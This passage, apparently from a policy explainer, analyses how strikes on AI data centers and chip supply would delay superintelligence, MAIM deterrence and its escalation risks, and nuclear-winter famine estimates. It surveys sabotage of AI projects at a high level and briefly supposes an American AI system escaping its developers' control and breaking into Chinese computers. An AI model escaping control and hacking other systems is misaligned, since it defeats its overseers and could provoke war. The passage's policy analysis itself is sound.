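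Destroying compute therefore limits the size of the models a project can train and also slows the improvement of its algorithms. The strike model calculates the delay as the gap between the dates when a country would reach the finish line with and without an attack.

### Why a single loss soon fades

In the model, a one-time attack that destroys 50% to 90% of a country's present compute has very little effect on when the country reaches superintelligence, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. Dean measures compute in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies widely used in 2024. He forecasts a world stock of 40 million at the end of 2026 and expects manufacturers to add another 60 million in 2027 alone.

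The table applies this to two losses at the end of 2026. In the first, an attack destroys 90% of the stock and production continues as planned. In the second, the stock survives but 90% of new production is lost. The table assumes that Dean's growth rate of 2.25 continues through 2028 and 2029 and that no chips wear out. The brackets show how much earlier the stock would have reached the same size without the attack.

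| End of year | Planned stock | After losing 90% of the stock once | After losing 90% of new production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 million | 4 million (3 years behind) | 40 million (on schedule) |
| 2027 | 100 million | 64 million (6 months) | 46 million (10 months) |
| 2028 | 225 million | 189 million (3 months) | 59 million (19 months) |
| 2029 | 506 million | 470 million (1 month) | 87 million (26 months) |

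Within a year of a one-time attack, the stock of computing hardware would be larger than before, even though the initial loss would look catastrophic. AI progress would be delayed slightly longer than the hardware, because researchers could not recover the time they lost for experiments in 2027.

The supply of AI compute has recently grown even faster than Dean assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100 equivalents sold, compared with Dean's forecast of 18 million. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The faster supply grows, the sooner a country recovers from a one-time loss.

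That growth might not last. Dean expects the yearly increase in chip production to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold after 2027, when AI will need a large share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity. The more slowly the stock grows, the longer a country would take to make up a loss. If the stock stopped growing, the country would have to replace the lost machines year by year, like any other capital.

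### Losing supply, and losing it repeatedly

An attack on chip supply does much more harm if it comes early. In the strike model, the longest delay it can cause is nearly ten times the longest delay from destroying existing machines. Most of the chips that an early-stage project will use don't exist yet, and production is concentrated in very few places, chiefly Taiwan. The effect shrinks as the project nears its goal, because by then it has installed most of the compute it needs.

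Attacking a country's existing machines and its supply of new ones together doesn't make the longest delay much longer. But the attack stays effective until later, because a country that has lost its machines depends on new ones again.

The longest delays in the model come from destroying new machines as they arrive. The attacker first destroys 90% of the country's compute and then 90% of whatever it adds each month, while damaged factories limit how much it can add. If factories made only a tenth of the planned chips and only a tenth of those survived, the country would have 1% of the compute it had planned. At Dean's growth rate, its hardware would be nearly six years behind schedule. The attacker would have to keep fighting for years while the country tried to stop it.

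Even this doesn't stop a determined country permanently. The surviving chips still allow some experiments, and bombing doesn't erase the algorithms researchers already know. Near the end, AI systems would also do much of the research, so algorithms could improve fast enough to make up for the missing hardware. In the model, attacks in the final year therefore never delay advanced AI by more than three years.

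An attacker would therefore do best to strike early, when it has the least evidence that superintelligence is coming. It also couldn't be sure how early it was. When the AI Futures Project improved its model in December 2025, its forecast for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Three months after that, it reported that one of its forecasters had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. These revisions are about as large as the delays an attack might cause.

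Waiting for clearer evidence could mean acting too late. One of the project's forecasters gave a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a plan that threatens to destroy states' compute to deter them from breaking an AI agreement. It warns that even detecting a violation within a few days might be too slow, because the intelligence explosion could already be over.

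### Pooling the surviving compute

A government that had lost most of its country's data centers could requisition the surviving chips and give them to its leading AI project. In the strike model, the project gets 90% of the country's remaining compute and 90% of later additions, and spends all of it on research. This reallocation almost cancels the delay from a combined attack on machines and supply.

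Pooling compute can achieve so much because the leading companies use only a modest share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Cloud customers, smaller AI companies and systems that recommend videos and advertisements use much of the rest.

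Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading company uses 20. The strike model assumes that serving customers initially takes 37% of the company's compute, which leaves 12.6 units for research. If an attack destroys 86 of the country's units and the government gives the company 90% of the remaining 14, the company again has 12.6 units for research. The next table repeats the calculation for companies that start with a larger share.

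| Leading company's share before the attack | National loss that pooling can fully offset |
|---|---|
| 20% | 86% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 80% | 44% |

The first row is closest to the situation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, so OpenAI was probably using no more than about a fifth of America's. But the leading companies are growing faster than the rest. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, expand their compute a third faster than the world does, and have about 80% within five years. If they split that equally, each would be near the second row. A company that had already moved most of its compute from customers to research would also gain less.

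The table shows only whether the project gets back to where it was the day before the attack. The project would still miss its planned growth unless the government kept adding new chips.

Countries that pool their compute in advance use up this reserve. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will centralize its compute in very large clusters so that at least one of its AI companies can nearly match the American ones. That would help China race but leave less compute to reassign after an attack.

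A weak attack might even speed up the leading project. One example presented with the strike model is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that alarms Washington into pooling American compute. The United States would have fewer chips than planned, but its leading project might have more.

The practical obstacles look manageable, at least for part of the stock. A government would deal with only a few large owners, and companies already transfer whole data centers by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site. Anthropic also runs its AI on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so mixed hardware needn't be an insurmountable obstacle. But scattered surviving data centers would suit many separate experiments better than one enormous training run.

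Pooling would also take computing power away from paying customers. Their fees help pay for new chips, so the government would have to replace that money too.

### How closely does progress follow compute?

The strike model's delays depend on how well research can continue with fewer chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make a separate estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

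Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C and the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C).

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much experiments help. Since both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates over those years, Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

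growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so the researchers could isolate the effect of compute. After they allowed for differences between families and tests, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons, or 95% when they also adjusted for how efficiently each model was trained. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models.

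Under this rule, slower growth in compute can cause long delays even without an attack. In OpenAI's own spending projections, the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do them with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the earlier trend implied.

These delays are at least as long as those from the larger campaigns in the strike model, mainly because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, a million AI researchers would make no difference without more chips, and there could be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving themselves on the hardware they have. The AI Futures Model allows for one, and software accounts for most of the progress toward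 AGI in the majority of its simulations.

If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the strike model probably understates the delay from a lasting loss of supply. But if AI can improve itself with little hardware, even a severe shortage would gain the attacker little time. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of its model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. A particularly important uncertainty is how much cutting the compute for experiments to a tenth of its usual level would slow research.

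Estimates agree more closely on the effect of a lasting tenfold cut in compute. At Dean's growth rate for the whole world, such a cut would set hardware back about 2.8 years. The leading company's compute grows faster in his forecast, about 3.4-fold a year, so the same cut would set it back just under two years. Under the proportional rule, AI's abilities would eventually lag by the same amount. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar rule of thumb, that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of about one to two years. These estimates aren't fully independent, because they all reflect how quickly compute and AI have recently advanced together, but they make a delay of a few years plausible.

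Some improvements in algorithms also help more at larger scale. Researchers at MIT compared an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. Switching to the transformer made computing 6.3 times as productive in small training runs, and 26 times as productive in runs with 30 times as much computing. If many improvements follow this pattern, the delay would be longer, because a country with few chips would get less out of the algorithms it already knows and its researchers might overlook new ones that help only in large runs.

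### If the money, the experts or the limits on the war fail

The strike model assumes that the defending government wants to keep racing and will spend whatever is necessary to stay on schedule. If the government gave up or agreed to a joint pause, the delay could be much longer, but the extra delay would result from a political decision that the loss of machines had only prompted.

Private investors might not share the government's determination. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of American GDP. Investors have since shown that they can lose confidence without an attack. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) describes a market crash in November that wiped out about $3 trillion. It attributes the earlier fall in AI stocks to doubts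 about revenue, and cites a Gartner forecast that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion from it.

The effect of lost funding could be large, because a country outgrows a one-time loss only if it keeps building. In the earlier example, an attack leaves 4 million of the 40 million H100 equivalents, and new production brings the stock to 64 million a year later. If frightened investors cut that production by half, the stock would be only 34 million, still below its level before the attack. A government could fill the gap, but it would be taking on one of the largest investment programs in the world in the middle of a war. (It could also spend more than investors would have, and shorten the delay.)

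More money would not immediately remove every delay. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports that equipment shortages, labor shortages and slow permits were already holding up data center projects. An attack would make the shortages worse, and new chips might sit in warehouses for months.

The model also counts only compute, so losing key researchers or the only copy of an AI model could make the delay longer than estimated. Forethought suggests that a state could instead copy its AI models and algorithmic discoveries out of its data centers just before an attack, giving it a decisive head start in the race to rebuild.

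After a first attack, the defender would probably spread out and fortify its data centers, as the UAE began to do. This would take time and money, but it would make repeated attacks, the most effective kind in the model, much harder.

An attack that delays one country may also delay the world by much less. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, a lead of one to two years. If an attack set the United States back by five years and left China untouched, the first superintelligence might arrive only a year or two late, in China. An attack on the supply of chips that both countries use would also slow China, which still relies on imported and smuggled Nvidia processors. But China's largest setback would probably come from American retaliation against Chinese data centers, and superintelligence might then be delayed worldwide by several years.

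Such an exchange would make it harder to assume that the war stays limited. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders in a crisis may have to decide quickly while coping with huge streams of AI-generated data, which makes miscalculation more likely. If the fighting spread to power grids, ports and cities, replacing the chips would take far longer than in the model, and if it became nuclear, there might be no one left able to replace them.

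## How might an attack on AI infrastructure lead to nuclear war?

The countries most likely to attack one another's AI projects have nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM, the standoff in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, hope these threats will keep the peace. Critics think that carrying them out, or even preparing to, could start a war that escalates to nuclear strikes.

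### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a ladder of escalation. A state begins by spying on a rival's AI projects. It may then secretly sabotage them, for example by using insiders to tamper with training data or hackers to spoil a training run. If that fails, it can openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. A later step is bombing the data center, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think would probably be unnecessary. At the top are broader hostilities, which can include threats against targets unrelated to AI.

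They also propose ways to keep sabotage from turning into general war. States should make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that a victim doesn't mistake a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of an invasion. States should also build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could help states distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only serves customers.

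In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Under MAIM, governments would therefore deliberately leave some of their most valuable assets exposed.

Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS review of the debate, has a longer and grimmer list of what China might do to stop the United States. It includes assassinating leading AI researchers and ends with two uses of nuclear weapons. China could strike AI infrastructure with tactical nuclear weapons, or detonate nuclear weapons high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would destroy electronics over a huge area. Delaney thinks the extreme steps are far less likely than cyberattacks.

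### Would the threats work?

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker has easier options. They say the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

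Who is right depends on how long a delay the attacker wants. A few cyberattacks might ruin a training run. But a delay of several years would probably require repeated attacks, because new chips soon replace lost ones and a government can pool whatever compute survives. An attacker who wanted that long a delay would face Mazarr's problem, and might have to choose between giving up and using nuclear weapons.

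Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which a state should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the point of "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

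But AI research is being automated gradually. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the work of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Delaney points out that the United States could expand its compute and training runs in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. There might also be little time to react. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks fully automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are of months to years.

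Even a believable threat might not stop a determined state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that halts its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. Suppose a state that keeps racing has a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence before anyone can stop it, and otherwise loses only its program. It might as well race. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten some further harm, H, large enough that

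0.9 × H > 0.1 × V,

where V is the value of winning. H must therefore be more than a ninth of V. The more a government expects from superintelligence, the more terrible the extra threat has to be.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the program. The racing state would have to spend money on defenses and might avoid the riskiest methods. If it continued, its rivals would learn what it intended and could consider "sober next steps", which might well mean war.

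A much milder threat would be enough if stopping meant that the rival stopped too, because each state would get something in return. In the example, a state would stop without any extra threat if it valued the joint slowdown at more than a tenth of the value of outright victory. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects.

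### Would they make war more likely?

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other would still have enough weapons to strike back. Under MAIM, a state protects itself by attacking before its rival's project succeeds. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily start a war over a misunderstanding.

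Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, because frightened states might attack early on poor information. They argue that agreed rules and inspections would make such attacks less likely. This is a fair defense of a version of MAIM in which rivals cooperate on inspections, but rivals might be least willing to cooperate when they most feared an attack.

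Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that both racing and deterrence raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but they don't try to settle which raises it more. Their main concern about MAIM is that it works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. A government that saw its AI program as ordinary business would regard sabotage as unprovoked aggression. Even if most officials understood the rules, someone important might not. The paper also describes a state that hides its most advanced project. A rival might fire missiles at a data center because it wrongly believed the project was there.

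Hendrycks and Khoja also address this kind of misunderstanding. They expect norms to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, and say that governments can keep using talks to clarify how they would respond. If talks fail, a first act of sabotage can show the victim that it has crossed a line. But they also say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. An anonymous attack might make racing harder, but the victim wouldn't know whose line it had crossed and might blame the wrong country.

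### How a limited attack could grow

Retaliation is the most direct route to a larger war. Delaney expects China to fear a fierce American response to any attack, especially to missile strikes on American soil. The United States could strengthen this fear by promising in advance to retaliate, but a president who had promised this would find it harder to hold back if China attacked anyway. Backing down could look weak at home, unless the government presented a slowdown in AI as its own decision, made for safety reasons.

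The American threat to answer some cyberattacks with nuclear weapons makes this worse. Hendrycks and Khoja offer it as an example of useful ambiguity, but the MAIM ladder includes cyberattacks on power plants near data centers. A Chinese planner would have to guess whether the threat covered an attack that also blacked out a city.

An attack could also damage systems that the armed forces use. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is closely linked to economic and military power, so an attack may seem more threatening than the attacker intended. Civilian and military infrastructure are already hard to separate. When Iran struck Amazon in the Gulf, it said it was punishing the company for helping the American military. If a country's armed forces analyzed satellite images in the same data center as an AI project, a strike on the project could stop that analysis just when they needed to know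 whether a bigger attack was coming. Putting data centers in remote places would reduce deaths, but it wouldn't solve this problem unless the military kept its work elsewhere.

The electromagnetic pulse is the most extreme attack on Delaney's list, and he thinks it could set AI back by years. But until the warheads exploded, American commanders couldn't be sure that the targets weren't cities or missile silos.

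A state that wants to secretly sabotage a rival's AI at short notice probably has to break into the rival's computers beforehand. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

An attack on AI infrastructure could also come after fighting over Taiwan had begun. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Once the United States and China were fighting there, Delaney says, attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish. They would also be more tempting, because the United States would have trouble replacing what it lost without Taiwan's chips. AI would therefore give both countries a reason to attack each other's homeland.

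### Could AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

A nuclear power normally expects to be able to retaliate because some of its weapons would survive any first strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might weaken that expectation. AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to find missiles and submarines, and autonomous weapons could quickly destroy the systems leaders use to command their nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues add that some analysts fear a missile defense that stops every missile.

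A state that expected to lose its deterrent, whether China or Russia, would have a reason to act while it still had one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A race between American and Chinese companies could therefore draw in Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads.

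James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues in an essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could defeat such an attempt, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

According to Delaney's review, governments can protect nuclear command systems from many cyberattacks by keeping them physically separate from outside networks. The review also says that tiny drones might block some missile launchers, but dozens of warheads could remain usable.

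A simple calculation supports Fearon. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average six would survive, and the chance of destroying all 600 would be about 1 in 400. But this assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If a superintelligence found one flaw that disabled the whole command system, the number of warheads would matter much less.

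Rendall and colleagues think that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon's argument can therefore help keep the peace only if the leaders of nuclear powers accept it. That may be hard for them, since nobody can test what a superintelligence could do before it exists.

Such fears could also lead governments to automate more of their response. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think the idea might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch, but that AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed at which machines operate. Leaders who kept the final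 decision could still have only a few minutes to make it, using AI analysis they had no time to check.

### How likely is preventive war?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios for war over AGI. They judge the probability of war to be low, but find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

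Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, summarizes the four things that matter in their framework:

- how large and how fast a shift in power leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

These factors suggest why a monopoly on AGI might be so dangerous. A state without AGI would be attacking a stronger rival because of a technology whose effects it could only guess at, while a state with AGI would know more about what the technology could do and might use it to make an attack easier and more effective. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise suggests that the first country to attain AGI might be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up, and raises the question of whether their nuclear weapons would still deter it.

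If Burdette and Demelash are right, MAIM concentrates on the less likely kind of attack, since its threats come mainly from states that are falling behind. Those threats would help prevent an attack by the leader only if they prevented a monopoly.

Burdette and Demelash's framework also casts doubt on the hope that abundance will bring peace. In their framework, the risk of attack is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the first country to get it will stay ahead. But leaders who expect explosive growth also have the most to lose from a war that destroys the future. Clark points out that this creates a dilemma for policy experts, because telling leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare or persuade them to attack.

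Delaney addresses a related question by breaking the case for MAIM into three steps and estimating how likely each is if the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Delaney's estimate | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China acts against American AI and delays it by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
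| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

Delaney describes the final 25% as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM slow AI by at least six months. It covers only cases in which the United States backs down, and is not the probability of nuclear war. His definition of the second step already includes a six-month delay, so his estimates imply at least a 42% chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States backs down.

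The most worrying cases are left out of the 25%. Delaney gives a 17% chance that China successfully disrupts American AI and the United States does *not* back down. That 17% includes cases where the United States could move its work to better-protected sites, or where the two countries could fight without using nuclear weapons, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. All these figures are Delaney's own judgments rather than calculations from data on past conflicts.

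Even a small risk of nuclear war can matter more than the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war would have a 1 in 50 chance of erasing humanity's future. In the earlier example of a future lasting 10,000 years, a three-year delay loses about 0.03% of the total. If an attack that caused this delay had more than about a 1.5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss from erasure would exceed the loss from the delay. At a 5% discount rate, the delay would be the larger loss even if nuclear war were certain, though the war's deaths would still count against the attack.

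### Should states protect their data centers?

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make such attacks harder to carry out. They would hide, scatter and fortify parts of their AI infrastructure, and keep backups. They would also continue investing in AI and watching each other's progress, so that neither feared falling far behind. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, without one country suddenly gaining total dominance. If he is wrong, the promises might not last.

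Others at RAND have reached similar conclusions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. According to Clark, Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading computing among fortified data centers with spare capacity in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of their paper.

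Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think that a secretive, heavily fortified race would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. Building the defenses would also take time, and a rival that saw them going up might attack before they were finished.

Protecting AI projects against hackers but not missiles could be especially dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI may become good enough at finding and fixing software flaws to keep out even skilled government hackers. If the buildings were still vulnerable to missiles, a frightened rival would be left with only its more violent options. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favor MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, so that rivals can still monitor and disrupt them without bombs.

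Weak security would also let rivals steal AI models, which might make war less likely. A state that could copy its rival's best model would have less reason to fear being left behind, though Delaney notes that China might lack the compute to make full use of it. But theft could give a dangerous model to people who would be less careful with it.

### What the United States and China have set up

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments took a first step toward managing AI crises by announcing a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The next meeting was due by November.

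Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the two governments were still developing the channel, which was to cover serious incidents involving either country's most advanced models. The governments also planned to share good practices for testing such models.

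A working channel could prevent some of the misunderstandings that critics of MAIM fear. If an American AI system escaped its developers' control and broke into Chinese computers, Washington could tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. The channel would be less useful after deliberate sabotage, because the attacker would have to admit what it had done or lie about it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that hotlines may become less effective as AI shortens the time for military decisions.

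The announcements don't define "incident", and their sentences about the channel don't mention sabotage or attacks on data centers. They also don't provide for the inspections and clearly stated thresholds that Hendrycks and his co-authors consider important for keeping sabotage limited.

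## Would a nuclear war end humanity's prospects or set them back?

Whether a nuclear war would end humanity's prospects depends on how many people would die at once, how many would starve afterwards, whether industrial civilization would collapse, and whether the survivors would ever rebuild it. People often conflate these four questions, though the evidence gets weaker from the first to the last. Physicists can calculate the effects of a blast fairly well, but nobody has observed a global civilization recovering from collapse.

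CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture at Stanford, gives rough comparisons of death tolls from Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied the subject for decades. Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as radioactive fallout. Environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, which approaches the population of the planet. Toon also says published estimates range from no deaths to everyone dying.

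### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter begins with the fires that nuclear explosions start. An explosion's flash of heat ignites materials kilometers away, and its blast wave breaks buildings open and starts more fires. If enough fuel burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot upward.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that the soot's effects depend heavily on how high it rises. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years. Sunlight heats the dark particles there, so they rise further and spread around the world. Less light reaches the ground, the land cools, rainfall drops and crops fail, including in countries that took no part in the war. The soot also damages the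 ozone layer, so more ultraviolet radiation gets through.

Large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 showed that smoke can rise this way and last for months. But even a small nuclear winter scenario involves at least 250 times as much soot as those fires sent up.

### How many would starve?

The best-known estimates of the famine come from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), who ran six war scenarios through models of the climate, crops and fisheries. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a submission to a United Nations panel, reviews their work. The table gives their results. A teragram (Tg) is a million tonnes, and the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima yielded about 15 kilotons.

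| War | Weapons on urban targets | Soot | Killed directly | Without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 Tg | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 Tg | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 Tg | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 Tg | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
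| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 Tg | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 Tg | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, temperatures over farmland fall by almost 15°C at the worst point, and calories from the main crops fall by about 90% within three or four years. Even the smallest war cuts those calories by 7%, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961.

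These figures depend on what people do as well as on the weather. Xia and colleagues assume that international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. In their model, each country then feeds as many people as it can and the rest get nothing, and farmers don't switch to hardier crops. But the model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would make the famine worse. It also doesn't subtract people killed by the bombs from those who need food, so adding the last two columns would count some people twice.

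The assumption that trade stops matters a lot in the smallest scenario. By the same study's figures, stopping trade in 2010, with no war and normal harvests, would have left about 350 million people without food. That is more than the 255 million in the table's first row because the war scenario also diverts animal feed to people.

If the world shared its food equally, wasted none and gave all usable feed crops to people, there would be enough for everyone with 47 Tg of soot, but not with 150 Tg. So whether 2.5 billion people starve in the 47 Tg scenario depends largely on politics.

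Rivers and colleagues (2024), whom Jehn cites, found a way to prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths even then. It would require continued trade, a great deal of aid and very fast adaptation, using foods such as seaweed, greenhouse crops and protein that microbes make in tanks. Jehn wrote the review with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on these foods, but he acknowledges that trade would be hard to maintain. Governments restricted exports during the rice crisis of 2007–2008, a far smaller shock, and nobody has a clear plan for keeping trade going after a nuclear war. Five billion deaths is therefore a plausible result of a very large war followed by a poor response, provided the soot rises as the model assumes.

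### Would the soot rise?

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, doubt that a nuclear war would end humanity's prospects. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they simulated an India–Pakistan war with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, following each stage from the fireball to the global climate. They found small, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter. An earlier team, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, the University of Colorado and Rutgers University, had reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the soot each team put into its climate model and the kind of fire it expected in a bombed city.

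Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers and a co-author of the famine study, led the response. He and his colleagues argued that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, and had stopped the simulation too soon. They also argued that the team had left out the heat that clouds release as they form, which would help smoke rise. Reisner and colleagues ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel for their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019). They said their wind, at 2.4 meters per second, was light enough for a firestorm, but agreed that the heat from clouds needed more work.

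A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* by Wagman and colleagues (2020), came from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory. It modeled individual smoke plumes and then put the resulting soot into a climate model. According to Jehn, its results depended on how much soot the fires made and how much material there was to burn. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a forum discussion, notes that the study estimated what would happen to the soot if firestorms formed, but not how likely firestorms are.

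The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Jehn reports that other scientists can't easily get the data and code they need to check the Los Alamos results. Critics call Robock's group too pessimistic, and many later studies of crops, oceans and famine rely on the same few climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Estimates of how well modern cities would burn vary so widely that they imply anything from no chance of nuclear winter to certainty.

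The dispute also concerns a smaller kind of war than the one most relevant to AI. The Los Alamos simulations cover bombs about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, while American, Russian and Chinese weapons are usually many times more powerful. Even someone who gave equal odds to the famine in the table's last row and to no famine at all would expect an average of 2.7 billion deaths from hunger, over seven times the number killed directly.

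### What official reviews have found

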